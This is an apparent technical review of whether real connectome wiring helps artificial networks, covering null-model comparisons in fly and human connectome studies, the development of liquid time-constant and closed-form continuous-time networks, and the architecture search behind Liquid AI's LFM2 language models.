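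In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026), a network built on the fruit fly connectome learned to add numbers. It averaged 92.8% on new sums, compared with 67.9% for rewired copies. The difference is large, but the fly network's average comes from only four runs, which varied widely, and the copies' average comes from eight runs on three rewired graphs. Stricter null models might shrink the lead, as they did for the fly-based network in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*. Addition is also a very easy task by current AI standards. To find out whether real wiring becomes more useful with scale, researchers would need to train both connectome-based and well-tuned standard networks on increasingly hard tasks and measure whether the gap widens.

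## Comparisons of real wiring with randomised wiring

A network built on a connectome may perform well because of its number of connections or its starting weights, rather than because of which neurons connect to which. To isolate the effect of the wiring, researchers compare the network with scrambled copies, called null models. In several studies from 2026, the real wiring's advantage shrank, vanished or reversed when researchers changed the null model, the starting weights or the tuning.

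### How researchers scramble a connectome

The simplest null model keeps only the numbers of neurons and connections and assigns the connections at random. Nervous systems contain hubs, but a random graph of this kind has almost none. If the real network performs better, its advantage might come simply from having hubs, regardless of what they connect to.

A degree-preserving null model randomises the wiring but keeps the hubs, the neurons with the most connections. To build one, the researcher picks two connections, a→b and c→d, and swaps their targets to make a→d and c→b. Every neuron keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing connections. The researcher rejects any swap that would duplicate an existing connection or link a neuron to itself, and repeats the procedure many thousands of times.

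A single swap can still transform a small circuit. Suppose that a sensor S reaches a motor neuron M through two other neurons, I and J:

S → I → J → M

Swapping the targets of S→I and J→M produces S→M and J→I, while I→J stays the same. Every neuron keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing connections, but the sensor S now drives the motor neuron M directly, and I and J send signals only to each other. If J is inhibitory and the other neurons are excitatory, activity in S used to suppress M and now excites it. If the two circuits perform differently, the cause could be the shorter route, the changed sign or the isolation of I and J, and one cannot tell which from the scores alone.

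### Leads that came from the starting weights

In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Nalin Dhiman compared the fly connectome with a random graph, using the fly visual model by Lappalainen's team. Its network of about 1.5 million connections had to report the direction of a moving edge. Dhiman first gave both versions the same starting weights, which earlier training had fitted to the connectome. After five training steps, the connectome's loss was 0.514 and the random graph's was 0.698. After ten steps, the losses were 0.499 and 0.557, so the gap had shrunk by about two thirds, as one would expect if the random graph was recovering from unsuitable starting weights.

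When both networks started from the same random weights, the random graph's loss was 0.002 lower than the connectome's. Dhiman had also found that the connectome did the task with less neural activity, which might save energy. Using the same random starting weights cut that difference from 1.21 to 0.03 after five steps, and a degree-preserving null removed the rest. The starting weights therefore explain nearly all of the connectome's advantages in loss and activity, although Dhiman attributes the disappearance of the activity advantage mainly to the null.

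This result shows that the original lead was misleading, but it is little evidence of how well the networks would perform after full training. Dhiman stopped after five or ten steps, whereas the original modellers trained for about 250,000. The losses suggest that the networks had barely begun to learn. The networks output a direction as two numbers, its cosine and sine. If the program averages the squared error over both, as is usual, a network that always outputs zeros has a loss of 0.5. The networks that started from random weights had a loss of about 0.52 after five steps.

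The degree-preserving copies also kept at least two thirds of the fly's connections, because Dhiman made 250,000 swaps for each copy and each swap changes two connections. Any benefit of the real wiring could therefore have survived in the copies. This matters less for the loss, because the fully random graph had already matched the connectome.

Liu trained versions of the same visual model for longer and, as a check, tested a mirrored copy in which every connection runs the opposite way across the visual field. This copy does for an upside-down scene what the original does for an upright one, so with suitable values its error can come within about 0.07 of the original's. With the values that training had fitted to the original, its error was 7.01, compared with 5.25 for the original and 5.74 for a copy whose visual filters Liu had scrambled. Predicting no motion at all would give an error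 of 5.77.

After 20,000 further training steps, the mirrored copy still had a slightly higher error than the scrambled one (5.60 against 5.47). Weights inherited from the real network can make an equivalent wiring look worse than a damaged one, and a moderate amount of retraining doesn't fix this. A decisive experiment would be to train the real network and many scrambled copies from random weights until they stopped improving. Neither Dhiman nor Liu did this. Liu trained the real wiring from scratch for 250,000 steps, but its error was still 5.59, worse than most of the published networks, so the training procedure would need fixing first.

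### Shortcuts from smell to movement

In Gyujeong Park's *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, the usual null models had the opposite bias and helped the scrambled networks. Park compressed the fly brain into 512 groups of neurons plus 1,000 of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells, and used the resulting network to control simulated agents that searched for food by smell in a two-dimensional world. Some versions of this world had a predator that chased the agents, and in some a share of the food was toxic. Agents with each kind of wiring evolved separately for 600 generations, in ten runs of each of four environments.

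Before the experiment, Park chose fitness averaged over the whole run as the main measure, and it showed no detectable difference between agents with the fly's wiring and agents with scrambled wiring. Near the end of evolution, however, the agents with scrambled wiring scored 0.20 to 0.22 higher. For scale, agents with the fly's wiring scored about 2.4 in a later experiment without toxic food.

The cause was the same as in the four-neuron example. In the fly's wiring, only 0.012% of the output from smell receptors goes straight to the groups that control movement. Two standard randomisations, one of them degree-preserving, raised this share to between 10.6% and 10.7%. They also shortened the typical route from a smell receptor to a movement group from three connections to one, which let the agents react to food more directly.

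Park then built two randomised controls that keep every connection leaving a sensory group or entering a movement group and scramble only the interior connections, replacing about nine in ten of them. The real wiring had an average advantage of 0.002 over one control and an average disadvantage of 0.074 against the other. Both 90% intervals lay within ±0.10, the range Park had set for treating two wirings as equivalent, though one reached −0.096. Differences within single environments were larger and less stable.

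To test whether the shortcuts caused the advantage, Park added them to the fly's wiring through targeted swaps. Average fitness near the end of the runs rose by 0.44, and it improved in all ten sets. The agents also came to rely more on smell: blocking it lowered fitness by 0.15 before the change and by 0.99 afterwards. When Park instead rewired the same number of sensory and movement connections without creating shortcuts, fitness stayed within 0.01 of the original. This is strong evidence that the shortcuts themselves mattered in this simulation.

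An engineer who wants the best forager could reasonably count the shortcuts as an improvement on the fly, but a biologist testing whether the interior wiring is useful has to keep the sensory and movement connections fixed. Even then, Park's task may have been a poor test of that wiring. One of the fly's longer routes passes through the mushroom body, where flies learn which smells predict food or danger. Park changed the meanings of the smells in every lifetime, which should have rewarded learning, but no agents evolved a detectable ability to learn them. In a task that agents could solve only by learning, a direct route to movement might help much less.

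### Tuning what the connectome leaves out

Even with a suitable null model, researchers have to choose the values missing from the connectome. Liu compared real and scrambled wiring under shared tuning, which uses the values chosen for the real wiring in both, and under separate tuning, which chooses values for each. Where measurements from real animals were available, Liu also used constrained tuning, which is separate tuning limited to values consistent with those measurements.

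Minnick and colleagues compared real and rewired fly brains, using settings for both networks that Shiu's team had calibrated on real wiring. This may have widened the gap in how many odour sources the two networks found.

The table shows the real wiring's lead over three kinds of scrambled copy. The mushroom-body scores measure how accurately a model remembers 60 odours, and the head-direction score measures how well a model remembers which way the fly is facing.

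| What Liu scrambled | Shared tuning | Separate tuning | Constrained tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets of reward and punishment dopamine neurons | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Whole head-direction circuit | +0.72 | about +0.61 | no suitable measurements |
| Outputs of Kenyon cells | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

The dopamine result held with all three methods. When a fly smells an odour along with a reward or punishment, dopamine neurons weaken the connections from active Kenyon cells to particular output neurons. Reward and punishment act mostly on different output neurons, so the fly can learn to approach one odour and avoid another. Mixing the two sets of targets blurred that distinction and made the model forget more.

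The head-direction circuit represents the fly's heading as a bump of activity on a ring of neurons. The bump has to persist in darkness, when the fly can't see any landmarks. With the real wiring it persisted at 42% of 400 settings, while with fully rewired circuits it never did. Scrambling only one part of the ring circuit did less damage, and some of these circuits held a bump at 5 to 10% of settings. The advantage of the real wiring is convincing within this model, although no independent data narrowed the range of settings.

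The claim about Kenyon-cell outputs reversed because it depends on an unknown value, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype. This subtype is one of three main ones and makes up 17.7% of all Kenyon cells. In Liu's model, its output connections are less useful for learning than those of the other two, so the real network stores less in memory when α′β′ cells make up more of the active cells. The randomised network mixes the outputs of all three subtypes, so its memory hardly depends on which subtype is active.

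Shared and separate tuning both favoured settings with few active α′β′ cells, where the real wiring has the advantage. But experiments suggest that these cells are the most excitable, so they should make up more than 17.7% of the active cells. When Liu required this, the real wiring did worse than the shuffled wiring by 0.09. Liu found a similar reversal when rewiring the connections instead of shuffling the cells' identities. The reversal was smaller when Liu allowed swaps only between neighbouring Kenyon cells, which is a more realistic null model but also leaves more of the original wiring in place.

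Brain imaging puts the α′β′ share higher still. An odour activates about 30% of α′β′ cells, compared with about 10% and 7% of the other two subtypes. With the numbers of cells in the connectome, the α′β′ share of active cells is

(917 × 0.30) / (917 × 0.30 + 1,771 × 0.10 + 2,489 × 0.07) ≈ 0.44

In a new set of simulations near this value, the network with real wiring learned adequately at only 1 of 120 settings, while the shuffled version did so at 34% of them. Real flies learn odours with this wiring, so probably either the model lacks a mechanism that flies use or the imaging conditions don't match those of the model's task. The reversal therefore shows that the original advantage was unreliable, but it doesn't show that the fly's wiring is poor.

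The organisation that helped in the mushroom body was fairly coarse. Shuffling Kenyon cells within a subtype made no clear difference at 97% of settings, and rewiring their inputs made no clear difference at 99%. An engineer borrowing from this circuit might need to copy only its division into groups, such as separate pathways for reward and punishment. The exact partners of each neuron might matter more on a different task.

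### A walking controller with fly wiring

FlyGM, the fly-wired controller in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, showed one of the larger reported advantages for real wiring. A team at Tsinghua University first trained it to imitate an expert controller, then improved it by reinforcement learning. They tested both the version without measured connection strengths or signs and a full version that sets them from synapse counts and predicted neurotransmitters.

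The team measured how far the simulated fly's orientation strayed from its target. These are the average errors on the sharpest turn for which it compared the networks:

| Controller | Error in degrees |
|---|---|
| Fly wiring with measured counts and signs | 8.29 |
| Fly wiring with equal connections | 11.00 |
| Fly wiring with equal connections and no neuron-specific values | 13.23 |
| Degree-preserving copy with equal connections | 13.55 |
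| Dense network | 13.90 |
| Random graph with equal connections | 125.36 |

The FlyGM paper compares 8.29 with 13.55, but those two networks differ in connection strengths and signs as well as wiring. Comparing the two networks with equal connections, at 11.00 and 13.55, is fairer and leaves about half of the reported gap.

The neuron-specific values in the table are trained numbers that let each neuron respond differently to its input. Without them, the error of the fly network with equal connections on sharp turns rose to 13.23, which is within the run-to-run variation of the rewired copy. The real wiring was therefore useful on sharp turns mainly in combination with these values. It helped more consistently on easier movements. During slow, straight walking, the fly network with equal connections had an error of 5.00 even without these values, compared with 7.84 for the rewired copy.

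The measured signs may contribute little to the full version's lower error. FlyGM treats glutamate as excitatory, but some fly neurons that release it inhibit others, such as those in the head-direction circuit, as in Liu's model. The synapse counts could explain the improvement instead. Testing a network with the measured counts but no signs would help separate the effects of counts and signs.

The comparison with the dense baseline is also less informative than it looks. The expert that FlyGM learned to imitate was a dense network with four hidden layers of 512 units, the same size as the baseline's main layers. Dense networks of roughly this size can therefore control the simulated fly well, and the baseline's higher error may come from how the team trained it or from its narrow input layer. The team trained all the networks with the same procedure and doesn't describe tuning each one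 separately. FlyGM also needs more memory and more computation per step than a dense controller, so fewer training steps wouldn't necessarily mean less total computation.

The FlyGM team didn't test a null that keeps the sensory and movement connections in place. The result can't be predicted from Park's experiment, because rewiring improved the agents in Park's simulation but made the FlyGM controller worse. Rewiring FlyGM might have cut useful routes to the leg controls or destroyed structure deeper in the brain.

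### Connectomes as fixed reservoirs

Training can compensate for unhelpful wiring, which makes the wiring's contribution hard to measure. One solution is to use a reservoir, a recurrent network whose internal weights never change. Researchers feed it a signal and train only a linear readout, which computes a weighted sum of the units' activities. If two reservoirs receive the same input and use the same kind of readout, a difference in their scores has to come from their fixed structure.

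*Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues, 2026) reviews several earlier comparisons. Suárez and colleagues reported in 2021 that the human connectome had a better memory for past inputs than 1,000 rewired copies, but only near the boundary between activity that dies away and activity that becomes chaotic. Away from that boundary, the rewired copies did better unless the score penalised long wiring. The group later released conn2res, a toolbox for running such tests. Damicelli and colleagues found in 2022 that networks based on human, macaque and marmoset connectomes could match ordinary reservoirs if their connections were random and diverse enough. Costi and colleagues found in 2025 that shuffling the fly connectome's weights had statistically the same effect as randomising its wiring.

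The last finding points to a problem with the usual null. Rewiring a network changes which regions connect, but it also changes which connections have the large weights. Bertamini and colleagues separated these effects. Let s be the connectome's score, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the scores of its rewired copies. Let s̄ be the average score when the wiring stays the same but the weights move around by the null's own rule. The connectome's lead is then

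(s − μ)/σ = (s̄ − μ)/σ + (s − s̄)/σ

The first term on the right measures the effect of the wiring, and the second measures the effect of weight placement. The team applied this to 200 adult human connectomes, using a standard task in which the network must reproduce a formula that depends on its last ten inputs. The average lead over a degree-preserving null was 0.98 standard deviations, with 0.70 from the wiring and 0.28 from weight placement. With two nulls that also try to preserve each region's total connection strength, weight placement accounted for 56% and 75% of the lead.

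The placement of weights matters partly because researchers usually rescale every reservoir network to the same largest eigenvalue, a measure of how strongly activity can sustain itself. A few large weights between hubs can raise this eigenvalue a great deal. Rescaling then weakens all the other connections, so the reservoir responds less to its input for reasons unrelated to its wiring.

The team also examined 524 newborns, born at 23 to 42 weeks of gestation. Their wiring gave an average lead of 2.28 standard deviations over the degree-preserving null, and the length of gestation explained less than 2% of the variation. Every infant was scanned at or after the equivalent of 37 weeks, so the preterm infants had already had some experience outside the womb. This limits how far the result supports Zador's argument that the genome supplies useful structure before learning begins.

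Artificial graphs also performed as well as the newborn connectomes. Bertamini and colleagues built small-world graphs and matched them to the connectomes in size, number of connections and weights. These graphs outperformed one null model by more than the connectomes did, and another by about the same amount. When the team removed the small-world structure, the graphs' advantage fell from 3.18 standard deviations to 0.08. A designer could therefore get the same benefit from a simple method of generating small-world graphs, without a map of any brain.

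The size of the newborns' advantage also depended on the readout. Engineers often penalise large readout weights to stop a network from fitting noise. In a sample of five infants born at term, the wiring's advantage over the degree-preserving null fell from 2.38 with almost no penalty to 0.10 with the strongest penalty tested. The advantage over a stricter null also varied with the penalty, but less so.

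These human maps use scans to estimate how strongly 83 or 90 brain regions connect, rather than showing synapses between individual neurons. They don't record a connection's direction or whether it is excitatory or inhibitory. On a memory test, a random reservoir with signed, one-way connections did much better than the human connectome, mostly because its connections ran one way. Engineered reservoirs also forecast a chaotic signal very slightly better, scoring 0.9991 against 0.9976. A connectome that outperforms rewired versions of itself may therefore still do worse than an ordinary engineered network.

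### Rules for a fair comparison

Tuning every network with equal effort is only the first requirement. The errors in these studies suggest several more for anyone who wants to show that real wiring helps:

- Start every network from weights that don't favour one wiring, and train until performance stops improving.
- For a claim about an animal, check that the model still works at settings consistent with measurements.
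- Choose a null that changes only the feature in question. Report how many connections the rewiring changed and how many steps separate sensors from outputs.
- Treat connection strengths and signs in the same way in the real network and the null.
- Add a matched artificial graph as well as a standard network, since a scrambled brain may be a weak competitor.

A placebo comparison can reveal bias that remains after these precautions. Liu took two random copies of a circuit, labelled one of them "real" and tuned the settings for it. An advantage for the real wiring is evidence for that wiring only if it is larger than the falsely labelled copy's. In the mushroom body, the falsely labelled copy had an advantage of about 0.016. In one part of the head-direction circuit, its advantage was 0.18, close to half of the 0.42 that the real wiring had appeared to gain under shared tuning.

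The 2026 studies by Dhiman, Park, Liu, Bertamini's group and the FlyGM team are preprints, and none appears to have been independently replicated yet. The NeurIPS site lists an earlier version of the fly controller, *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila*, but the listing doesn't show that anyone has reproduced the results.

Some researchers repeated parts of their own work. Liu wrote down four predictions about the Kenyon-cell reversal before running new simulations, and all four held. Park ran ten more sets of runs in two of the environments. In one of them, one interior-scrambling null had originally beaten the real wiring by 0.26 and the degree-preserving null had beaten it by 0.40, but neither lead reappeared in the new runs. Ten runs were evidently too few to settle the result for a single environment.

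Shared tests would make such claims easier to check. Park cites flybench, software that B. Cho released in 2026 to test the behaviour of whole-connectome fly simulations, with shuffled and degree-preserving controls. These two kinds of control created the shortcuts in Park's experiment, so flybench users testing a task that rewards quick reactions should also run a control that keeps the sensory and movement connections fixed.

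## Liquid neural networks, from worm-inspired equations to commercial language models

Ramin Hasani, Mathias Lechner and their colleagues, who had trained the worm's touch circuit to balance a pole, later dropped the measured wiring but kept the equations for its neurons. They called the result a liquid network, a recurrent network in which the input changes how quickly each neuron responds. The inventors report that liquid networks steer cars and drones more reliably than much larger networks. In 2023 several of them founded a company, Liquid AI, which now develops language models. The company included its founders' inventions among the candidates when it searched for the best design for those models, but it selected a different design.

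### A neuron whose speed depends on its input

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, start from a standard description of a neuron that doesn't spike. Its voltage x leaks away at a rate set by a time constant τ, while its synapses supply a current S:

dx/dt = −x/τ + S

As in the touch-circuit controller, the current through a chemical synapse shrinks to zero as the receiving neuron's voltage approaches a particular value, A:

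S = f(A − x)

Here f represents how far the synapse's ion channels are open. In the artificial network, f is a trained function of the input and of the other neurons' activity. Substituting S into the first equation gives the liquid time-constant neuron:

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA

The number multiplying x determines how fast the neuron responds. Its inverse is the effective time constant, the time the neuron takes to cover about 63% of the distance to its final value:

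τ / (1 + τf)

Suppose τ is 1 second and A is 1. With f = 0, the effective time constant is 1 second and x decays towards 0. With f = 3, the time constant falls to 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 seconds and x moves towards 0.75. A strong input therefore makes the neuron respond four times as fast and changes the value it settles at. In an older continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN), τ stays fixed and the input enters only as an added term.

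Hasani and colleagues proved that when f is a sigmoid, a smooth function that never goes below zero, the effective time constant can't exceed τ and x stays between fixed limits however large the input becomes. Sriram Sankaranarayanan, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, praised this stability in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover a More Flexible Approach to Machine Learning*. Hasani (2020) lists him as an external reviewer of the dissertation from which the team's driving study came, so he isn't a wholly independent judge. The guarantee rules out runaway activity, but a stable controller can still hold the wrong steering angle.

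To run the network, a computer has to solve these equations in small steps, and the simplest method can fail badly. With f = 3, a starting value of 0 and steps of 1 second, multiplying the current rate of change by the step length gives 3, then −6, then 21, although the neuron should settle at 0.75. Hasani and colleagues instead used this update:

x(t + Δt) = (x(t) + Δt·f·A) / (1 + Δt(1/τ + f))

The same steps now give 0.60, 0.72 and 0.744. The method is stable, but the computer may have to repeat it several times for every input.

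The team compared the network with three other continuous-time networks and with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network whose trained gates control what it stores and forgets. The liquid network had the best average over five runs on four of the seven tasks. Its largest gain was in predicting traffic, where its squared error was 0.099 against 0.169 for the LSTM. Its lead in detecting whether a room was occupied, 94.63% against 94.54% for the CT-RNN, one of the continuous-time networks, was smaller than the variation between runs. The LSTM did better at recognising digits and human activities and at predicting power use. Hasani and colleagues acknowledged that their network took more time and memory than simpler continuous-time models, and that it wasn't the obvious choice for tasks that depend on events far in the past.

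### Removing the equation solver

In Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022), *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks*, the team replaced the step-by-step calculation with a formula. They began with a single neuron that doesn't feed back to itself, and added a term A/τ to its equation to make it easier to solve:

dx/dt = (1/τ + f)(A − x)

If x starts at x₀, the exact solution is

x(t) = A + (x₀ − A)e^(−t/τ − F(t))

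where F(t) is the total of f over the time since the start. F depends on the whole history of the input I, so it usually has no simple formula. The team replaced it with the present value of f multiplied by t, and added a correction factor:

x(t) ≈ A + (x₀ − A)e^(−(1/τ + f(I))t) f(−I)

They proved that for values of f between 0 and 1, the error from this replacement is at most |x₀ − A|e^(−t/τ). This bound starts at the distance between x₀ and A and falls to about 5% of it after three time constants. *Deep Sequence Modeling with Quantum Dynamics* (2026), which proposes a rival architecture, notes that the approximation gets worse when f is large compared with the leak.

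The added term also changes how the neuron behaves. When f = 0, the original decays to 0, while the modified version moves to A. To test whether this mattered, Hasani and colleagues put the values from a trained driving network into the formula, which reproduced the output neuron's activity with a mean squared error of 0.006. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one network on one task.

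The formula was still hard to train, because the exponential shrinks so quickly that little error signal gets through. The team therefore replaced the exponential with a sigmoid σ, and replaced the constants with two more trained networks, g and h:

x = σ(−ft)g + (1 − σ(−ft))h

This is the closed-form continuous-time network, or CfC. When data arrive irregularly, t can represent the time since the last input. With f = 1, g has a weight of 27% after a gap of 1 and 5% after a gap of 3, so the state moves from g to h as the gap grows. This is useful for hospital measurements, which nurses may take ten minutes or six hours apart.

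When inputs arrive at regular intervals, t carries no new information and the formula is much like the gates already used in LSTMs. *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* (2023) accordingly treats f here as an "adaptive gating mechanism" instead of a time constant.

The gain in speed was large. On a test of identifying human activities from a phone's motion sensors, the CfC took 0.084 minutes for one pass through the training data, while the most accurate solver-based network in the comparison took 8.49 minutes. The claim that accuracy didn't suffer is less well supported. The CfC scored 84.9% on this test and its best variant 87.0%. In 2020 the team had reported 88.2% for the original liquid network on what appears to be the same test, but the 2022 table omits that result.

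On another task, predicting the movements of a simulated walking robot, the CfC's error was 0.643, compared with 0.662 for the original liquid network and 0.761 for a transformer. The team took 11 of the 15 baseline scores from an earlier paper rather than retuning those networks itself. A variant that places the CfC inside a second memory, such as an LSTM's, had the lowest error, 0.617.

Cantini and colleagues later addressed the approximation with a method that calculates an exact closed-form solution to any desired precision, according to the survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026).

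### How much of the worm remains

The wiring changed along with the equations. In *Designing worm-inspired neural networks for interpretable robotic control* (2019), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues built new controllers from patterns of communication between pairs of neurons, instead of copying a whole circuit as before.

The next step was the neural circuit policy, a sparse network whose four layers are sensory neurons, interneurons, command neurons and motor neurons. The order resembles the worm's route from sensation to movement, in which command neurons such as AVA and AVB drive backward and forward crawling. But no unit corresponds to a named neuron in the worm. The designer chooses the number of neurons in each layer, and a program draws the connections at random within set limits.

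| Design | Taken from animals | Added by engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Touch-circuit controller (2018) | Neuron and synapse equations, measured connections | Links to a robot's sensors and motors, training by random search |
| Liquid time-constant network (2020) | Neuron and synapse equations | Trained function f, equation solver, backpropagation |
| Neural circuit policy (2020) | Neuron and synapse equations, order of the layers | Random connections within each set of rules, a vision network in front |
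| CfC (2022) | The idea that input changes a neuron's speed | Smooth gate and three trained functions |

Even the equations aren't specific to the worm. *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators* (2018) drew on models of the leech and the parasite *Ascaris* as well as *C. elegans*. In the equations, a synapse passes less current as the receiving cell nears a particular voltage, which is also true of synapses in mammals. Hasani and colleagues describe their model as only "loosely" inspired by biology. Quanta Magazine reported that every neuron in the networks they were using at the time was connected to every other, whereas the worm's neurons connect selectively.

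Good results from liquid networks therefore support the use of a type of neuron, and sometimes of sparse layers, but they can't show that the C. elegans connectome is a good design for a machine.

### Driving with 19 neurons

The best-known liquid network kept a car in its lane. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) used a convolutional network to turn each camera image into 32 numbers, called features. A neural circuit policy of 19 neurons and 253 synapses then turned the features into a steering command. The policy used about a quarter of the 969 connections (19 × 51) that would exist if every neuron received signals from all 32 features and all 19 neurons.

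The team compared it with a large feedforward convolutional network, an LSTM and a CT-RNN. Yuan (2020) reported on the technology site Synced that the complete liquid system was 63 times smaller than the convolutional network, and that its controller was 970 times sparser than the LSTM's and 241 times sparser than the CT-RNN's.

In a passive test, each network predicted steering from recorded images, and the LSTM did best. In an active test, each network drove, so a mistake changed the next camera images and small errors could build up. The team also added random noise to the images, with variances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the strongest noise has a standard deviation of about 0.55. With this noise, the LSTM no longer drove properly, while the team reports that the liquid controller was more robust.

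The reversal is a good reason to test controllers by letting them drive. It is weaker evidence that the liquid neuron itself helps, because the neural circuit policy differed from its rivals in both neurons and wiring. The team also chose the networks' settings based on results on the passive data, without an exhaustive search. An LSTM chosen for how well it drove under noise would have been a stricter baseline.

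A 2022 experiment by Hasani and colleagues helps a little to separate the causes. They tested CfCs on lane keeping, with about 4,000 trained parameters in the recurrent part. Under heavy noise, the CfCs, like the earlier liquid controller, continued to rely on the same parts of the image, while the LSTM and the convolutional network did not. This effect evidently does not require an exact solution of the neuron's equation.

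### How far people can inspect the controller

The team claimed that people could both understand and rely on the controller. MIT CSAIL, where some of the inventors worked, denied in its announcement *New deep learning models require fewer neurons* that the controller had to be a "black box". In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani said that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified".

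Lechner and colleagues examined which parts of the image influenced the steering, how active each neuron was during a drive, and how each neuron's time constant changed. They found that the network relied mainly on the edge of the road and the horizon, which is sensible for lane keeping. Because the network has only 19 neurons, a person can inspect each one, which would be impractical in a network with thousands.

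But the controller never receives the image. Suppose the car swerves because the convolutional network treats a long shadow as the edge of the road. An engineer could trace the swerve back through the 19 neurons to a high value in, say, feature 17. The controller would have responded correctly to that value, and the error would be in the convolutional network. There, the value came from many layers of trained filters and has no agreed meaning. A map of influential pixels might point to the shadow, but it wouldn't explain why the filters treated it as a road edge.

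The small controller helps engineers narrow down the source of a fault. If the features look normal but the steering is wrong, the fault is in the controller, which they can study in detail. A full audit would still need to include the vision network and show that engineers can use its findings to predict new failures or correct old ones.

### Drones in unfamiliar surroundings

Flying drones was a harder test because the scenery changed between training and use. Before the results were published, Quanta Magazine reported that the MIT group had trained a drone in a forest and moved it to the city of Cambridge, and that Lechner called the early results encouraging.

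Makram Chahine and colleagues published the full study in 2023 as *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*. They trained networks on human demonstrations to fly towards a target using a camera, then tested them in surroundings that weren't in the training data. They concluded that only the liquid networks, in both their solver-based and closed-form versions, remained robust under these changes. They attributed this to the liquid networks learning the features that mattered for the task and ignoring the background.

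This is more useful evidence than accuracy on a fixed dataset, because real robots often encounter new scenery. But co-authors Hasani, Lechner and Daniela Rus helped invent liquid networks, and "only the liquid networks" compares them only with the other networks the team trained. To show that the neuron itself provides the robustness, another group would need to repeat the flights with baselines trained using domain randomisation of colours, backgrounds and lighting.

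### Comparisons by other groups

Researchers outside the original team have given a more mixed assessment. Zong, Bierly and colleagues (2025) reviewed liquid and conventional recurrent networks in *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization*. They considered liquid networks promising for noisy data and unfamiliar conditions, but listed approximation error as a weakness of CfCs and the need for expert tuning as a weakness of neural circuit policies. They also named scaling to larger problems as a priority for future research.

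Thu, Oo and Supnithi (2026) trained CfCs and LSTMs on four tasks in *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition*. The CfC was slightly more accurate on digits recorded by an event camera, which reports changes in brightness (99.38% against 99.13%). The LSTM was more accurate on sketches (97.01% against 95.77%) and had a lower character error rate on handwriting (10.9% against 12.4%). The handwriting comparison favoured the LSTM, which had twice as many units and could read each line in both directions. Thu and colleagues mistakenly say in their appendix that the CfC had the lower error rate on handwriting.

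They also removed part of the input after training, to imitate a failing sensor. These are the resulting accuracies:

| Input removed | Digits, LSTM | Digits, CfC | Sketches, LSTM | Sketches, CfC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 98.7% | 94.4% | 92.7% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 91.8% | 74.3% | 68.8% |
| 50% | 58.3% | 71.7% | 40.9% | 41.5% |
| 70% | 36.5% | 39.7% | 18.4% | 22.5% |

The CfC had a large advantage on digits when a moderate amount of data was missing. On sketches, it did worse than the LSTM with 30% missing and slightly better with 70% missing, where both were close to the 10% accuracy expected from guessing among ten categories. Thu and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

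Their fourth task was to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hospital records. A CfC with 256 units raised 2 false alarms, compared with 151 for an LSTM with 128 units, and Thu and colleagues recommend it for that reason. But it detected only 10% of sepsis cases, while the LSTM detected 22%. A programmer can usually trade false alarms against missed cases by changing the score at which a model raises an alarm, so comparing the models at a single setting doesn't show which is better. The LSTM had a higher F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error, at 0.27 against 0.19.

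Researchers are still finding uses for the closed-form unit. *MTLiquid* (2026) applies it to lightweight health monitors, where irregular timing is common. *Liquid Gated Attention* (2026) adds a liquid gate to the attention operation used in transformers. *Liquid Neural Networks as a Drop-in Continuous-Time Deformation Field* (2026) uses CfC layers to model moving three-dimensional scenes. Its image quality is 42.03 decibels, compared with 41.54 for an ordinary layered network, which is equivalent to about 11% less squared error. The system has no recurrence between video frames, so this gain can't come from a liquid neuron's memory.

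### What Liquid AI's own search chose

Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (December 2025) describes language models with 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters that run on phones and laptops. The company chose their design through an automated search over many kinds of layer. The candidates included the CfC and Liquid-S4, which builds a simplified liquid neuron into a state-space model, a type of recurrent layer that can process long sequences efficiently. They also included the popular state-space model Mamba, short convolutions, and several forms of attention.

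The search judged each candidate in several steps:

1. Train it on a reference dataset and score it on more than 50 internal tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following and other skills.
2. Run it on a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra phone and an AMD laptop processor. Measure the delay before the first token, the time for each later token and the peak use of memory.
3. Discard it if it exceeds the limits for delay or memory.
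4. Keep it only if no other candidate matches it on quality, speed and memory while beating it on at least one of them.

In an earlier search, Liquid AI had used substitutes for these measurements that were easier to obtain, such as how well a model predicts text and how much data it stores while running. The company found that these substitutes didn't reliably predict test scores or speed on a real device.

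At every model size, the search chose mostly gated short convolutions, with a few attention layers. The model with 1.2 billion parameters has 10 convolution layers and 6 attention layers, and the one with 2.6 billion has 22 and 8. For each channel in a convolution layer, the calculation at token t is

zₜ = k₀Bₜuₜ + k₁Bₜ₋₁uₜ₋₁ + k₂Bₜ₋₂uₜ₋₂

The layer multiplies zₜ by another gate, Cₜ, before a final linear step. u, B and C are all computed from the layer's input, and the three values of k are trained weights. Each layer therefore combines the current token with the two before it. On their own, ten such layers could pass information forward by only 20 tokens. The models accept about 32,000 tokens, so the attention layers have to carry information over longer distances.

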